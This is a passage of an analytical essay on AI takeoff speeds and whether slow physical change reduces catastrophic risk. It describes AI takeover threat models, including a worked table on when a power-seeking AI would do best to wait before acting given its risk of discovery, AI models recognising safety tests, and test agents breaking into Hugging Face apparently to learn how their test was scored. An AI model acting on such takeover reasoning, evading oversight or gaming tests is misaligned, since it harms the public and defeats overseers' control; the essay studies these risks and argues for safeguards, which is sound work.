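Making algorithms improve four times faster cuts the wait for the software milestone by three-quarters, but the wait for the output milestone by only a tenth. Making industry double faster cuts the wait for the output milestone by more than half, but doesn't change when the software milestone arrives.

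The starting case also shows that how fast a takeoff looks depends on what is measured. AI software becomes a thousand times as efficient in 20 months. But if the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, world output never quite doubles within a single year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

In practice, the clocks would affect one another. If the robot industry's first doubling took a year and each later one took a fifth less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about 4.5 years instead of ten. Laboratory work could also begin before the software milestone. But the algorithm clock would slow down if AI research needed more chips than existing factories could make, or if it couldn't make good use of many workers at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the second possibility.

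### Four scenarios

**Fast in software and in industry.** In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research, improve rapidly and then remove the physical bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a bold version of this view, in which automated AI engineers solve robotics and all the other bottlenecks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect something similar in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They argue that once AI does as much thinking as people do, total research effort will grow fast enough to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The main uncertainty is how much progress the extra thinking will produce. They accept that it will produce less in fields with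 slow or expensive experiments, but still expect explosive industrial growth.

**Fast in software, slow in industry.** In this scenario, AI becomes far more capable within a year or two, but laboratories, factories and institutions need much longer to make use of it. Amodei's forecast that the main benefits will take five to ten years is close to this. The world might look strange for some time, with superhuman AI mathematicians and programmers but ordinary roads, houses and hospitals.

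Takeoff could be slow in both AI research and the wider economy if experiments and computing power limit the research, and people and organisations take decades to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow economic change. McGrew's view that automating research brings a one-time gain fits the slow research, though he hasn't endorsed the whole scenario. The economy might resemble the business version of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be at a constant rate of growth.

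**Growth is slow at first, then fast once robots build robots.** In this scenario, AI takes over tasks gradually, and growth changes little until machines can do almost all of them. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In a simulation of his model with Tonetti, explosive growth comes after decades of partial automation. Erdil's views also allow for this scenario. He doubts that an intelligence explosion will come before 2029 but has defended the case for explosive growth from wider automation.

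A software takeoff that stalls could also lead to a later one driven by hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for greater chip production. These figures are judgements, but if they are right, the feedback loops most likely to keep going are also the ones that need slow physical work.

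### How hard are the radical technologies?

Ajeya Cotra's forecast fits the fastest scenario. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI systems to invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two after they start, they will probably have developed near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom).

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra argued that people disagree about AI largely because they differ on how much it will speed up science, technology and physical production. Predictions of its effect on economic growth differ by a factor of 1,000, according to the podcast. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

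JS Denain and Anson Ho answered Cotra in July 2026, in the Epoch AI essay that also questioned the comparison between factories and fruit flies. (Epoch AI notes that the essay gives their own views.) They find it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they automate AI research. Their objection is to the next step, from a large number of brilliant AI workers to radical technology within a couple of years. How long that takes depends on how hard each technology is to build, and they say almost nobody has tried to work this out. They propose a method with three steps:

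1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do. One might assume that each AI system can replace a remote worker and runs on one high-end chip, and then say how many there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long these systems would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

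By a rough estimate, a one-tonne spacecraft travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about a fifth of the world's annual energy use, and a real engine would need more than that to accelerate it. A one-gram probe at the same speed needs only a millionth as much. Industrial capacity could therefore be the main obstacle to large spacecraft, while progress on small probes might depend more on finding a workable design.

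For nanotechnology, the most useful facts would be how many experiments have to be done one after another and how long each takes. If the work took 40 rounds of two weeks each, it would be done in about a year and a half, which fits Cotra's forecast. If each round took two months, it would take almost seven years. Nobody knows the right numbers, but a chemist could estimate them for the first few steps.

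Denain and Ho know of only one public example of their method, Binder's design for a solar power system that doubles in weeks. Older work on possible future technologies is similar but leaves out assumptions about AI. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Denain and Ho cite him to show that such work can succeed, and admit that they picked successful cases. His example also shows the method's main weakness, because he was right about what was possible but couldn't use his equation to predict when people would build it.

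Denain and Ho respond to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by suggesting that researchers start with something easier, such as a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts. If those systems could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still succeed, but the result would be useful because anyone who expected the technology soon would have to say which further ability would make the difference.

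Denain and Ho have shown that Cotra's timetable needs more support, but not that it is wrong. Her forecast also combines technologies that may face different obstacles.

### What observers should measure

Total economic output would be a poor early warning of takeoff. In the starting case with three clocks, the robot industry doubles every year but adds less than 3 percentage points to world growth even in its sixth year. Denain and Ho also point out that GDP is little help in predicting when particular technologies will arrive, and that measured growth could fall under full automation because of how statisticians calculate it.

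Economists can test for weak links more directly by tracking the price of a fixed kind of AI work, such as translating a standard contract, and its share of spending. If the price falls tenfold and θ is −1, that share should fall by about two-thirds. If θ is above zero, the share should rise. Economists can't use total spending on AI for this test, because it also rises when AI takes over new tasks.

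Other measurements would follow the three clocks:

| Measurement | Fast in both | Fast software, slow industry | Slow in both | Slow, then fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms on the same chips | Rises sharply soon | Rises sharply soon | Changes little | Changes little at first |
| Time from a new design to a working device | Falls sharply soon | Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Falls slowly, then sharply |
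| Doubling time of robots doing useful work | A year or less soon | Several years | Several years | Several years, then a year or less |
| Human hours needed to make one more robot, including its parts and factory | Fall towards zero soon | Stay high | Stay high | Fall steadily, then approach zero |

The two scenarios with fast software could look alike for the first year or two, because even a rapidly doubling robot industry would still be small. The first visible difference might be how long it takes to turn a design into a working device. If laboratories began to produce working machines in weeks instead of years, physical bottlenecks would be easing, even if there were still few robots.

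Tracking the human hours needed to make each robot would be the best way to tell whether slow growth will last or is only a slow start. The count has to include the work of miners, machine-tool makers and builders as well as the robot factory's staff, because a company could fully automate its own assembly line and still depend on thousands of people elsewhere to double its output.

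## Whether slow physical change makes catastrophe less likely

If factories, laboratories and laws will change slowly however good AI becomes, the world may seem to have years to deal with any danger. This reassuring argument has four premises:

1. AI can do serious harm only through power over the physical world.
2. That power needs slow inputs, such as factories, robots, materials and trained people.
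3. People will see those inputs building up.
4. They will use the time to prevent the harm.

The argument is meant to cover both people who misuse AI and AI systems that act against people's wishes. Its strength depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and physical limits are most reassuring about human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argues that killing everyone would not be easy. He and his colleagues found that nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone and that pandemics were a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

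According to The Sociable, RAND thinks that to threaten extinction, an AI system would need to aim for it, gain access to the computers that control important machinery, deceive or persuade people, and keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is physically demanding. But an attack could kill millions of people, or an AI system could take control of governments, long before any AI could maintain itself.

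### Harm without a body

A computer program can't pick anything up. Jackson argues more generally in *Interface bound agents #3* that an agent can only push its surroundings towards a goal through its actuators, the outputs that act on the world. However intelligent the agent is, it can't send more information through them than they can carry.

But a small amount of information can have very large effects, such as a few words ordering a missile launch. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the best argument against an AI takeover, but replies that AI systems could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met.

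Some serious harm also happens largely inside computers. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed later in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

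The agents didn't have to wait for a factory or a shipment, and in both cases the developer found out after the damage was done. But both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and METR thought the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face was to find out how the test was scored, so the incidents don't show that AI systems are trying to seize power. They also don't show that AI agents could cause lasting physical damage or keep control of a system once people had noticed.

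The first premise is strongest when applied to lasting control. People can disconnect a computer, restore its data or go back to working on paper, so an AI system that has broken into a network still needs some way to stop them. It might use physical force, but it might also persuade the people in charge to leave it running. So the premise is wrong about some kinds of damage and only partly right about a takeover.

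### An attacker can choose the easiest problem

Most of the evidence for slow change comes from projects that need many things to go right. Curing every disease means solving thousands of problems, including the hard ones. An attacker needs only one method that works, so they can ignore any that would need a long experiment or a new factory.

A medical programme that has to solve ten problems, with a 90 per cent chance of solving each, has only a 35 per cent chance of solving them all. An attacker who can try ten methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, has a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. Both figures assume that the chances are independent. The programme is like a case with θ far below zero, while the attacker's choice is like a case with θ so high that only the best result counts.

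An attacker can also use people, money and machines that already exist instead of building a new economy, as conquerors have often done. Kokotajlo points out that Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. He started with a few hundred Spaniards, and most of the people who fought on his side came from local states that were already enemies of the Aztecs.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip the slow organisational changes that their economic forecast depends on. Their reassurance about misuse rests on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do. They point to fuzzers, programs that find security faults by feeding software unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better at this than any unaided person, and anyone can download them, but they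 have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better.

Choosing the easiest method doesn't remove every delay, because each method has steps of its own. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack still depends on materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to write down. How much physical delay an attacker would face varies a lot between kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | New physical inputs | What mainly sets the pace |
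|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Almost none | Finding a weakness before defenders fix it |
| Manipulation | Almost none | People's attention, trust and willingness to act |
| Biological attack | Materials, equipment and skilled hands | Obtaining them and doing laboratory work |
| Military force built from scratch | Weapons, fuel and factories | Industrial production |
| Military force taken over | Few, if the weapons already exist | Gaining control of the weapons or of the people who command them |

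A harm can be hard to cause even when nothing physical delays it. Manipulation, for example, needs no materials, but in the persuasion experiments most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months.

Amodei worries most about biological attacks. Causing mass death takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two rarely go together, because someone able to make a biological weapon usually has years of training and a career to lose. AI could give the ability to people who have only the motive. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, or 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in 100,000 has the ability, and motive and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If AI gave the ability to one person in 100, the expected number would be 80.

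These figures are invented, and the step from one in 100,000 to one in 100 assumes that good advice is enough. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from the AI models of mid-2025. Anthropic said in June 2026 that an unrestricted version of its Mythos 5 model could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Physical and practical barriers therefore still seem to matter, but nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

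How long an AI system would need to gain military force depends on what people have already automated. If it had to build an army, it would need years of production. But Cotra argues that once countries rely on fully automated armed forces, AI systems could take over trivially if they wanted to. People would already have built the forces they needed. Armed forces could reach this point before most of the economy changes, because adoption is uneven. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the pace depends on the most aggressive users, and that the users who matter most are AI developers, governments and armed forces. As evidence it cites $800 million of US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies in 2025. It accepts that industry faces more barriers. The contracts show that the armed forces are interested in AI, but not that they will let it control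 weapons.

Catastrophe may not require superintelligence either. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they worked together. They would need many chips and a lot of money or equipment to get that far, so this danger depends more on how much people have built for AI and handed over to it.

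In June 2026 the investor Sarah Guo argued publicly that AI's slow spread through the economy would soften a takeoff. Chris Painter of METR replied that a true superintelligence would overcome the obstacles to that spread. They could both be right about different periods. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI system delays the system's benefits but also limits the damage it can do. If a superintelligence can get what it wants another way, the hospital's delay protects only the hospital. Painter's reply is a form of the workaround argument, so it holds only where a fast enough workaround exists.

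### What people would see

Mines, power stations and robot factories are hard to hide. Suppose people notice a new robot industry when it reaches 1 per cent of today's world output, and then need five years to agree on rules and enforce them. If the industry doubles every four years, it will have grown to about 2.4 per cent by then. If it doubles every year, it will have reached 32 per cent. A slow industrial takeoff would therefore give people a much better chance to correct mistakes while they were still small.

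However, the danger may not depend on the size of that industry. Kokotajlo thinks people should worry about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He gives several reasons why it might come before economic growth speeds up. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace millions of them, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction. An AI system whose safety training had failed might not need to defeat anyone if it could convince officials that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as many respected people would probably already be saying.

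Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching only output would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. The example is less useful as evidence about speed, since the conquests took two centuries and people at the time could see the ships and forts. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

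Rules can also keep economic growth slow even when AI is powerful. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives housing and medicine as examples of sectors where governments might block most uses of AI. Very powerful AI tools could then exist without making most people richer. A government that concluded from slow growth that AI was weak would be mistaking the effect of its own rules for a limit of the technology.

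This objection is a strong argument against relying on economic output. It does much less to undermine the whole premise, because governments can also test AI systems directly, count AI chips and ask developers how much of their research is automated. The risk is that officials will wait for the economic figures because they already collect and trust them.

Even a visible build-up might not look like a threat. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see an AI system building ordinary robots and attack before it finished. But companies will want robot factories for profit, and voters will want the jobs and cheap goods they bring. If people were building these factories anyway, an AI system might not need to build them in secret.

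### Whether an AI system would wait

For now, AI systems depend on people to run power stations, repair equipment and make chips. Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. She argues that AI systems would have to reach this point before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. She thinks AI systems could become self-sufficient within five years and are more likely than not to do so within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, puts the chance of this within 20 years below 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years.

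A post by AI Impacts concludes that an AI system that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. Advanced chips last about five to seven years, and the power grid would fail much sooner without people to run it. An AI system might believe it could make chips and run the grid itself, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would be more likely to notice, because an AI system making chips is easier to detect than one lying about its goals.

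The argument applies only to an AI system that has long-term goals and needs to survive to pursue them. It doesn't cover a person who uses AI to kill, or an AI system that doesn't care what happens to it. A reader of the post also objected that the argument overstates the AI's problem because it leaves out partial solutions that a system that wanted to survive would look for.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still depending on people for essential physical work. Lee accepts that in theory an AI system could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

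The number of people AI systems depend on therefore matters. Cotra guesses that it is now tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to bribe or coerce enough of them. Lee doubts that it would fall so far, because the remaining jobs are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for even 1 per cent of the work, someone has to be there.

An AI system that wanted control might therefore have a reason to wait until it needed fewer people. But waiting has risks for the AI too, since its developer could discover its aims or replace it with a newer model. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the choice is simple only if takeover would be very easy, and otherwise involves complicated trade-offs. Suppose the chance of success is 20 per cent now and rises by 20 points a year, while each year brings a 30 per cent chance of discovery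 or replacement:

| Years it waits | Chance of success if it gets that far | Overall chance with a 30% yearly risk | Overall chance with a 60% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 16% |
| 2 | 60% | 29% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 27% | 5% |

The system does best to wait two years if the yearly risk is 30 per cent, but to act at once if it is 60 per cent, even though it is still likely to fail. It might also decide not to try if it could get most of what it wanted by cooperating. Better monitoring and frequent replacement could therefore lead to earlier, weaker attempts, which would be dangerous but would at least warn people.

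If an AI system does wait, its good behaviour is weak evidence about its aims. Suppose a trustworthy system passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time and one that is biding its time passes 98 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the odds that the system is trustworthy by only about 1 per cent. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's safety evaluations, so the worry is not just theoretical. Recognising a test makes the results harder to trust, though it doesn't show that a system has hidden aims.

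Because AI systems depend on people, they are less likely to kill everyone immediately, and people have years in which they could refuse to cooperate. But if those years pass without trouble, people might take that as proof of safety and give AI systems more control.

### Whether people would use the time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what would happen if technology sped up but human decision-making did not. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The speedup would be like a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

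If physical change is slow, this squeeze is weaker, since new weapons and factories arrive later than the designs for them. AI advisers might also help officials decide faster. But some delays come from fixed schedules that better advice doesn't shorten. The FDA, for example, has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance.

More time also helps only if people use it. In his slides, Narayanan says of catastrophic risk that "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor sound less confident in their later essay, where they call US policy on resilience "underwhelming" and say that governments still have a lot to do. They blame a political system in which many groups can block action, which slows the response to AI as well as its spread.

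Slow change can even make people less likely to respond. If companies and ministries hand a few more decisions to AI each year, people may never see a reason to stop. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* says people could lose control either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually. A slow takeoff gives more warning of a quick loss of control but may do little to prevent a gradual one.

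### What to prepare for

Anyone who counts on physical limits to make catastrophe less likely should want to strengthen those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They want AI-assisted security testing to protect schools, hospitals and power grids from hackers, and rewards for people who report security flaws. They doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI capabilities from attackers for long, because they think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

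Someone who expects capabilities to grow quickly will want safeguards in place before any sign of trouble appears in the economy. Cotra says developers shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before introducing measures to align and control their systems. Amodei wants companies to study what happens inside their models, monitor how the models behave in use and publish the problems they find. MacAskill and Moorhouse say some safeguards are possible only in advance. For example, countries are more likely to agree to share power before anyone knows who will have the most powerful AI.

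These programmes differ on how far governments should restrict AI models, but protecting the slow steps that remain makes sense under both. If an attack needs five steps and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each, the whole attack has a 33 per cent chance of success. If better controls cut the chance at just one step to 10 per cent, that falls to 4 per cent. For biological risks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps. These measures work even if the attacker has an excellent AI adviser, because advice doesn't supply the materials. But an attacker can choose between suppliers as well as between methods, so screening achieves much less if some suppliers don't do it.

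The equivalent for military force is to keep people in control of weapons, even where automation would be faster. An army that does this may worry about losing to one that doesn't, so this protection probably depends on agreements between rivals, which take time to negotiate.

Protecting slow steps can conflict with speeding up science. Governments can shorten a three-year wait for a permit to build flats without adding to the risk of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. An automated laboratory that takes orders over the internet is a harder case, because it could save a researcher months of work but could also do the skilled lab work that an attacker can't. Its owners would need to check customers and their orders, as many suppliers of synthetic DNA already do, because there may no longer be a technician at the bench to notice something wrong.
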